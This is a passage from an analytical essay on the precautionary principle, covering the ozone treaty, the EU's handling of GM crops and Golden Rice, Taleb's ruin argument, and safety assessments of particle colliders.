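Governments had signed a convention in Vienna on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the Halley findings appeared. It committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years, and members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

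When the negotiators met, scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the ozone hole. Two weeks after the signing, researchers who had flown instruments through the hole announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest.

| Step | What scientists had observed by then |
|---|---|
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, but no ozone loss traced to them |
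| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | The same, since the Halley results were still unpublished |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | A deep hole over Antarctica, with its cause in dispute |
| Full phase-out agreed, 1990 | Strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole, and smaller losses over northern countries |

Supporters of precaution often cite the Protocol as action ahead of proof, and they are right that it came before the cause of the damage was proven. People who prefer to learn and adapt, as Adam Thierer does, can also cite it as support, because the strong measures came only after people had seen the damage. But the slow repair weakens their case, since the hole that scientists reported in 1985 will probably still be forming each spring in the 2050s.

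The Protocol's rules for revision were at least as important as its first targets. Members had to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, starting in 1990. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, and the change would bind every member without a new treaty. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The Protocol imposed its limits in stages and had a working procedure for revising them, which the American guidelines on recombinant DNA had lacked during the 30 months they were frozen.

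### What the substitutes cost

Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder than replacing them in spray cans. The new refrigerants, mostly hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), at first cost several times as much per kilogram, and engineers had to redesign compressors and lubricants. But the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Some electronics companies saved money when they stopped cleaning circuit boards with CFCs. In 1990 the richer members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs.

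A study commissioned by the Canadian government in 1997 estimated the worldwide cost of the Protocol up to 2060 at about $235 billion. It put the gains to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, without pricing the skin cancers that the treaty would prevent. Canada had championed the Protocol, and any 60-year forecast is rough, but the cost would exceed these benefits only if the study had overestimated them by a factor of nearly two.

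HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to phase them down too.

DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, 13 years after its promise. Critics have suspected that it changed sides because it expected to sell the replacements at a higher price, while the treaty stopped rivals from undercutting it with cheap CFCs. That may well have made the decision easier, and DuPont's position resembles that of Bruce Yandle's bootleggers. But DuPont had resisted the restrictions for more than a decade, so its interest in the substitutes can't explain where the warning came from.

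### The world avoided

The damage a treaty prevents can't be observed, so it has to be estimated. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a computer model in which atmospheric chemistry, sunlight and winds all affect one another. They let emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals grow by 3% a year from 1974, and compared the result with a simulation in which emissions were limited. Their growth rate was modest compared with the 1960s, when American production of fluorocarbons rose by almost 9% a year, but over nine decades it makes annual emissions about 15 times as large.

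In the simulation without CFC limits, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe losses over the poles lasted all year instead of only in spring. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Before that drop, people could have monitored tropical ozone for decades and found little to worry about.

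*It's official*, a geologist's commentary on the study, notes that the model did not account for warming of the sea surface by the extra CFCs, which are greenhouse gases. The model also left out the chemical effects of stronger ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere.

A larger limitation is that nobody in the simulation reacts to the damage. Governments would almost certainly have restricted CFCs at some point as ozone disappeared and skin cancer increased. The 67% figure measures the effect of unlimited growth, not how much was gained by acting in 1978 or 1987 instead of, say, 1995. That comparison matters most for deciding whether to act on an early warning.

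### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor an official assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The last complete one, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* adds that the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals high above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it stood before the ozone hole. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

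Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research finding that spacecraft debris and rising emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay it by up to a decade. In November, ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that the ozone hole was expected to end in the 2070s.

The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone loss more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. In the agency's announcement (NOAA, 2026), Paul Newman, who led the simulation study, says the hole would have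 been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

### Is ozone a hand-picked success?

People who favour restricting a technology often cite ozone, but they chose a case whose outcome supports their view, as Ting Zhu did in using alternating current to argue the opposite. Even Richard Stolarski, who had studied chlorine and ozone since the early 1970s and worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't thought the Protocol would work as well as it has.

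The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, faced the same objection. In 2001 it published a volume of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings and people had been harmed as a result. The editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. The agency's second volume, published in 2013, included a review undertaken to find such examples.

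Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and lists. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist.

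About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some high mountain forests. For another third, in which the review includes mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the others fell into three smaller groups: alarms on which no government had acted, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism; cases in which critics had dismissed one hazard and overlooked another; and trade-offs, such as nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism.

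Hansen and Tickner accepted only four cases as genuine false alarms:

- In 1971, US officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977, the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- US regulators were reluctant to let companies use radiation to kill germs in food.

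Only the last two restricted a product or a technology. The swine flu programme did the most harm. It began after a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this option. Officials thought, with some reason, that distribution would take too long. In 1957, flu had spread widely when only about a quarter of the doses had been given. Still, they could have bought the vaccine at once and decided later whether to give the injections that caused the harm.

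The 88 cases are examples that critics of regulation chose, not a sample of warnings, so the count of four doesn't show how often warnings are false. It therefore doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced", or the claim in BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* that early alarms about new technologies are "rarely false". The result is mainly a finding about the critics, and a damaging one, because they had every reason to pick their best cases and about a third of these were real dangers.

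The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low by excluding every unsettled case. If all of those cases proved harmless, and governments had acted on each, the total would rise from four to more than 30. The MMR scare doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though it led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated. For parents who had to decide whether to believe the warning, it was a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner chose their definition because they wanted to know how often precaution leads to needless regulation. But a person judging a new warning needs to know how often such warnings are wrong, whether or not a government acts on them.

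The agency was not neutral either. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the same European Environment Agency volume, blames opposition to the principle on "vested interests" and on scientists who fail to acknowledge uncertainty. This is a reason to check how the cases were sorted, although a less sympathetic reviewer sorting the same 88 cases would still be working from the critics' list.

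A list of this kind also misses forgotten warnings. If a scientist warned of a harm in 1980, the harm never occurred, and nobody wrote a book about it, the review was unlikely to include the case. To estimate how often speculative warnings prove false, someone would have to record them before the outcomes were known and then follow every one.

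## Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops for more than five years after October 1998, although nobody had shown that the existing ones harmed people. Breeders make GM crops by inserting genes, often from another species, with techniques that grew out of the experiments debated at Asilomar. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. Most early varieties either survived a weedkiller that killed the plants around them or made their own insecticide, using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt).

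Opponents feared that the new proteins might cause allergies or slow poisoning, and that pollen would carry the added genes into wild plants, where nobody could remove them. Regulators could test for some of this, such as by checking whether a protein resembled a known allergen. But Europeans at the time had little trust in official assurances about food. In 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle.

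The restriction did little harm to European shoppers, because the first GM crops made farmers' work easier but offered shoppers almost no benefit. Farmers in exporting countries lost sales, and seed companies lost a market. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that the restriction helped some European firms that sold pesticides GM crops threatened to replace. That would make those firms bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's sense, meaning groups that profit from a rule others support on moral grounds, but it doesn't explain why so many shoppers objected to GM food.

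Member states imposed the moratorium without passing a law. Each new crop needed the support of enough of them, and in June 1999 five (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Their stated condition for ending the block was therefore new legislation, not evidence about safety. The EU passed the rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweet maize, Bt-11, in 2004.

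### The Commission's conditions for precaution

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) came out during the moratorium. It allows precaution only when someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and scientists cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure should then meet six conditions, and the moratorium falls short on most of them.

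| Condition | What it requires | The moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the chosen level of protection, and a total ban is not always the answer | It held up every application, whatever the crop |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable situations get the same treatment | Crops approved before it began stayed legal |
| Consistency | The measure resembles those in similar fields where the science is complete | Breeders could still sell varieties made with radiation or chemicals |
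| Costs and benefits | Officials compare acting with not acting | An unofficial block required no comparison |
| Review | Officials revise the measure as the science changes | It ended when new legislation arrived |
| Responsibility for evidence | Someone has the job of producing the missing evidence | Companies had already submitted safety files, and more data would not have ended the block |

The conditions restrict governments less than they appear to. Politicians choose the level of protection, so a government that sets it very high can defend almost any ban as proportionate. The comparison of costs and benefits includes non-financial factors, such as whether the public will accept an option, and health takes precedence over economic considerations. A measure has no expiry date and may last as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

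But the Commission rejected the strongest versions of precaution. It accepts that a producer may sometimes have to prove a product is safe, as drug companies do, but says this "cannot be made a general rule". That position would rule out the Sierra Club's demand that proponents always prove harmlessness. The Commission also says that doing nothing is sometimes the right response to an uncertain danger, and warns against using precaution as disguised protectionism.

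### The Pfizer judgment

An EU court applied similar principles in September 2002, in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer. Farmers put small doses in animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Doctors use related antibiotics to treat dangerous infections, and scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people.

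Denmark was the first to ban virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish evidence too weak to justify the ban and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as further evidence that antibiotic resistance could spread from animals to people, but the committee replied that it contained nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, where member governments vote, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed as an interim measure.

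Pfizer sued, arguing that the Council was pursuing zero risk for political reasons. The court accepted that this would have been unlawful. It held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified, according to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002). The court also said that a risk must involve some probability of harm, according to its press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

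The court nevertheless upheld the ban because it found that the Council had more than conjecture. Three scientific studies supported a link between the additive and resistance in people, and doctors had seen antibiotic resistance around the world. Resistance is also practically irreversible, so the Council did not have to wait for more research. Pfizer argued that doctors could switch to newer drugs and that the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. The judges answered that doctors need as many working antibiotics as possible and governments may protect the most vulnerable patients.

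The judges also ruled that politicians may overrule a scientific committee, which has no democratic mandate, if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. Segnana approves, because scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. But the judges would intervene only if the politicians had made a manifest error. In a companion case, they upheld a ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, even though the committee had given no opinion on it.

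The rule against hypothetical risks is therefore narrower than it seems. It would block a restriction if the government could only say "who knows what might happen", but probably not if the government had a plausible mechanism and a few supporting studies. The case was also easier to judge than one about mirror bacteria would be, because antibiotic resistance was already a familiar problem and the doubt was about one of its causes.

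### The WTO ruling and the national opt-outs

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's GM moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They had a large stake in the result because they grew 80% of the world's GM crops, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal*. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. In September 2006, the WTO published the panel's finding that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006).

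Both sides could claim support from the ruling. The Office of the US Trade Representative announced that the panel had upheld its central claims. Lim and Lim (2006), who analysed the interim report for the campaign group Third World Network in *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, replied that the panel had faulted the EU only for not applying its own rules, and that any country could still pass strict laws or reject a GM crop. Telos' legal commentary, *GMO's, WTO and the EU*, supports the narrower reading, because the EU's breach was undue delay in completing approvals. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. It also declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, according to a trade-press report carried by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale.

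The EU was thus at fault for not deciding. If it had openly rejected a crop, it would have had to give reasons that others could challenge, but the moratorium let it keep the crop out without giving any.

The panel was more critical of the six countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) that had banned crops the EU had already approved. It found that they had not provided sufficient scientific evidence of a risk, according to the sustainability institute IISD. A 2015 EU directive lets a country ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without having to show that EU scientists misjudged its safety. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, used this right that year.

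The opt-outs let governments be more honest, because one that wanted to protect small farms or sell GM-free produce could say so instead of exaggerating a hazard. European livestock still ate large amounts of imported GM soya, so the opt-outs changed what farmers grew much more than what people ate.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his writing on rare events, thinks GM crops should be severely limited even without evidence of harm. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that precaution should be decisive only where the possible result is ruin, a loss from which the whole system can never recover. They compare ruin to a gambler losing everything and being unable to keep playing.

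If each of n independent trials has a chance p of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance per trial, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 1,000 trials and more than 99% after 5,000. Taleb and colleagues use a smaller risk, one in 10,000, which would take about 10,000 trials to reach 63%. Anyone who accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

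They also argue that the loss has no upper limit, because they measure harm by its duration as well as its severity, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

They do not apply this rule to nuclear power on a small scale. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the hazards extensively and the damage stays far short of global, so governments can weigh costs against benefits. If nuclear power became so widespread that its harm might not stay local, they would invoke precaution there too. (Taleb discloses that an association of US nuclear operators paid him to lecture in 2011.)

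Some critics argue that GM crops are dangerous even in small amounts because plants reproduce and cross with wild relatives. A few varieties also cover huge areas, and most people eat them in some form. Traditional breeders worked slowly and in many places, so a harmful variety would usually fail locally before it could spread. In the critics' view, a company that moves a gene from a fish into a tomato skips this long selection.

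### Does the argument fit crops?

The 63% figure depends on the trials being independent, but if inserting genes has some general flaw, many crops will share it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and that if it is dangerous, each new crop has a 1% chance of causing ruin. The first crop still carries a 0.1% risk, but the risk over 1,000 crops is about 10% instead of 63%. A safe record also becomes evidence that the technology is harmless, so after 100 crops without disaster, the chance that it is dangerous should fall from 10% to about 4%.

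This correction helps the case for GM crops less than it might seem to, because even a 10% chance of ending life on Earth would be intolerable. Taleb and colleagues are also right that having survived so far is weak evidence of safety when the risk is small. If each crop carried an independent 0.1% risk of ruin, there would still be about a 37% chance of introducing 1,000 crops without ruin.

Their premise about global spread is weaker. Michael Crawley and colleagues planted GM oilseed rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in 12 British habitats and followed them for ten years. They reported in 2001 that the GM plants were no more invasive or persistent than ordinary ones, and that the rape, maize and beet had died out at every site within four years. They cautioned that plants with a trait such as drought tolerance might behave differently. Some crops do escape, and American researchers have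 found GM oilseed rape growing along roads across North Dakota. But to cause ruin, an escaped gene would have to help plants survive in the wild, spread across continents and do damage that nobody could contain.

Taleb and colleagues think they don't need to describe such a chain because analysts can establish that a risk is systemic "without determining the specifics". But a danger nobody has specified is a poor reason to single out one method of breeding. Their worry about planting the same crop everywhere is better grounded, though it also applies to conventionally bred crops. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of it shared a trait that conventional breeders had introduced.

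The formula also requires the risk of each trial to stay above zero. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. The dispute is therefore about whether GM crops belong in that group, which the formula can't determine. Even if every risk is above zero, the total doesn't always approach certainty. A risk that starts at 0.1% and halves with each new crop never adds up to more than 0.2%. Plant breeders have also released more than 3,000 varieties by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes many random mutations at once. Like GM crops, these plants had no long period of natural selection, so anyone who accepts them needs to explain why GM crops carry a lasting risk of ruin that these plants don't.

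Banning GM crops may also carry a chance of ruin, if one of them could save the food supply from a future blight. Both choices would then risk an infinite loss, and comparing the losses could not show which choice is better. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine "a deceitful strategy" and note that the United States used more than 40% of its maize for fuel. That is a fair point about hunger today, which has other remedies, but it does not show that a ban is free of catastrophic risk.

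### What two decades of planting showed

Because of Europe's caution, people in western Europe had eaten far less GM food than Americans, who had eaten it since the mid-1990s. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism and other conditions in the two populations, and found no differences it could attribute to GM food. After reviewing more than 900 publications, the committee found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe than conventional ones.

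The committee also found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, though it warned that long-term changes in the environment are hard to interpret. It did find that many weeds had become resistant to the weedkiller farmers used with GM crops, which it considered a serious agricultural problem.

The evidence counts heavily against ordinary shoppers' fear in 1998 that GM food would make people ill. However, a small or very slow effect might not show up in national health trends, and no review of the evidence can rule out an extremely rare catastrophe.

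The most widely cited figures on the benefits of GM crops come from Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, who combined 147 studies in 2014. On average, farmers who adopted the crops used 37% less chemical pesticide, harvested 22% more and earned 68% more profit. Insect-resistant crops did better than weedkiller-tolerant ones, and farmers in developing countries gained more than those in rich countries.

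Critics object that farmers who try new seeds may be richer or more skilled than their neighbours, so their wealth or skill may account for some of the gain. The weight of pesticide used is also a poor measure of its toxicity. Other critics objected that Klümper and Qaim included reports from outside academic journals, but these showed smaller yield gains than the journal articles, so excluding them would have raised the average. The National Academies found no sign that GM crops had sped up long-term yield growth in the United States. This is compatible with Klümper and Qaim's result, because Bt crops add most where farmers previously had little protection from insects. A European farmer with good pest control should therefore not expect a 22% gain.

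### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

People outside Europe may have more to lose from delay. Golden Rice is genetically modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of going blind. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version of the rice in 2000, and more than 20 years passed before any country let farmers grow it commercially.

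In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over the previous decade. They used a model in which a government may sensibly wait before taking a step it can't undo, the idea behind Arrow and Fisher's argument about unspoiled land. In this model, waiting made sense only if the government perceived the costs of Golden Rice to be at least $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman took that figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

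Both figures assume that the rice was available from the early 2000s. The life-year estimate also depends on how many farmers would have grown it and how much of it poor families would have eaten. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that the rice wasn't ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into local varieties, and the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines reported in 2014 that its trial plants yielded less than the ordinary variety. Indian researchers later found that in one version the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene the plant needed for normal growth.

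If no usable variety could have existed before about 2014, precaution caused almost none of the loss of 1.4 million life years. Supporters of the rice reply that strict rules slowed the technical work too, because breeders needed permission for each field trial and had to choose early which version to put through expensive safety tests. Protesters also tore up a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. Nobody has convincingly separated the delay caused by precaution from the delay caused by technical problems, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate of the harm from precaution than as the harm campaigners are responsible for. Taleb and colleagues argue that adding vitamin supplements to food can treat the same deficiency. This reduces the benefit of the rice, but such programmes do not reach every child.

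Responsibility is easier to assign in the Philippines, which approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing the precautionary principle and a lack of scientific agreement, and halted planting until government agencies could prove the rice was safe. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found no safety problem with it.

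The order also covered an insect-resistant Bt aubergine. The Philippine Supreme Court had stopped its field trials on precautionary grounds in December 2015, then set that ruling aside in July 2016 because the trials had already finished.

Under the Pfizer judgment, a government would have needed some scientific indication of harm, but the Philippine appeal court treated the lack of full agreement as enough. The court's order also stopped the farm-scale planting that could have shown whether the rice improved children's health.

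### New rules for gene-edited plants

The EU began to loosen its restrictions in 2026. Newer methods can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, or add a gene from a plant it could have crossed with naturally. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 GMO law covered plants made by new methods of mutation. The European Commission proposed separate rules for the newer methods in 2023, arguing that science had outpaced the law. Parliament and member governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. A legal commentary, Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), calls this the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades.

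The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes the two categories the law creates. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, they treat the plant as conventional, although seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the seeds. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. Individual countries can refuse to let farmers grow them.

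The new law is closer to the Commission's conditions of 2000 than the moratorium was, because restrictions now depend more on what has changed in the plant than on how the breeder changed it. The National Academies had recommended much the same approach in 2016. But Parliament insisted that no plant engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide could qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. Excluding weedkiller-tolerant plants fails the Commission's own test of consistency. Farmers may have good reasons to worry about resistant weeds, but weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape bred by older methods raises the same worry, and the GMO law does not restrict it.

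The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court ruling that prompted it. Until then, even the plants in the lighter category remain under the old GMO rules.

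## Particle colliders and the fear of destroying the Earth

People who feared particle colliders could name several ways one might destroy the Earth, because physicists had already described them in scientific journals. Taleb and colleagues, by contrast, did not specify how a GM crop would ruin the planet.

A collider speeds up two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and crashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. The first public alarm came in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to collide gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Another followed over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border. The LHC mostly collides protons, at much higher energies than RHIC.

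### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

The protons and neutrons in ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Theorists have speculated that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of such matter is called a strangelet. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, turn them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

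In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues identify four conditions that would all have to hold for a collider to destroy the Earth by making strange matter. They consider each one unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and their charge would have to be negative, because a positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no damage.

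Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might start vacuum decay, in which a bubble of the lower-energy state would spread at the speed of light, destroying the Earth and everything else in its path.

The third fear was that the LHC would make a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC is much too weak to produce a black hole. But in some theories space has extra dimensions, and gravity becomes strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make one. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and one this small should vanish almost instantly. Nobody has directly observed this radiation, so critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

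### The cosmic-ray argument

The main evidence for safety comes from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, set out the argument for CERN:

1. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts produces a collision as violent as one in the LHC when it hits a stationary proton.
2. At the measured rate, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of this energy have hit the Earth since it formed.
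3. The LHC's two main detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions each over the life of the experiments. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.
4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone about a billion.
5. Both still exist, so such collisions do not destroy planets or stars.

The cosmic-ray argument works well for vacuum decay, because a bubble would spread regardless of the speed of the particles that started it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that cosmic rays had already produced about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC's planned total was about 2 × 10¹¹.

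The cosmic-ray argument has a gap for strangelets and black holes. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, anything it produces keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. Collider beams meet head-on, so what they produce can be almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up as it hit other matter, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one of either kind could stay and grow.

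In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) addressed the gap for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare or non-existent. Jaffe and colleagues note that this argument does not rule out a strangelet that lasts long enough to do damage on Earth but decays before it reaches a star. They answer that assuming such a particle makes the astronomical evidence inapplicable but does not make the danger any more likely.

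For black holes, Giddings and Mangano (2008) closed the gap in the cosmic-ray argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking was wrong and the black holes were stable. A charged black hole would slow down inside the Earth or the Sun as other charged particles do, so the original argument covers it, but a neutral one would pass through both.

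They therefore looked for denser targets. A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star, with about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth, and a heavy enough one would stop the neutral black holes that threaten the Earth soonest. Even if all cosmic rays are iron nuclei, an unfavourable assumption, such a star would have collected thousands of these black holes in ten million years. The black holes would have destroyed it within about 80 million years, yet astronomers know of suitable white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

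If space has four or more extra dimensions, some of the black holes could escape from white dwarfs. But in that case, a black hole trapped in the Earth would need around 100 billion years to grow dangerous, and the Sun will die long before that. Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, provide a further check. Their magnetic fields weaken incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano counted black holes that cosmic rays would make in a companion star and that would then hit the neutron star. This check is less certain because it depends on what the most energetic cosmic rays consist of.

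### How small a chance is small enough?

In the early studies of RHIC, physicists calculated the largest probability of disaster consistent with the survival of the Moon or the stars, rather than estimating the actual probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepts that the true risk may well be zero, but objects that physicists presented these upper limits as reassuring when they weren't.

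In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that limits on the risk as high as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and tightened the calculation, which gave a limit of about one in 100,000 on their most cautious assumptions. With six billion people alive at the time, that limit allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues' main limit for RHIC's ten-year life, two in 100 million, allows up to 120. Kent argues that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the same expected number of people.

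Dar and colleagues had also written that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At their own upper limit on the risk, the chance of disaster over that period would be about 63%, calculated the same way as in Taleb's argument about repeated exposure to ruin.

Kent looked for a better standard in British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. Scaling this limit to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth gives a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count equally, and the Earth could support people for another billion years, the maximum falls to about 10⁻²².

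Alvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. Others proposed comparing the risk from colliders with the risk from asteroids, which might have roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction each year. Kent replies that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't excuse adding an avoidable one. A better objection is that his standard ignores the benefits of research, which he concedes is partly fair. His complaint about procedure doesn't depend on the exact figure. Nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk beforehand, so the physicists Brookhaven consulted applied their own standards. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not seek fresh approval after Jaffe and colleagues revised their review.

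### What if the safety argument is wrong?

CERN's physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Such a figure is hard to rely on because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is vastly larger.

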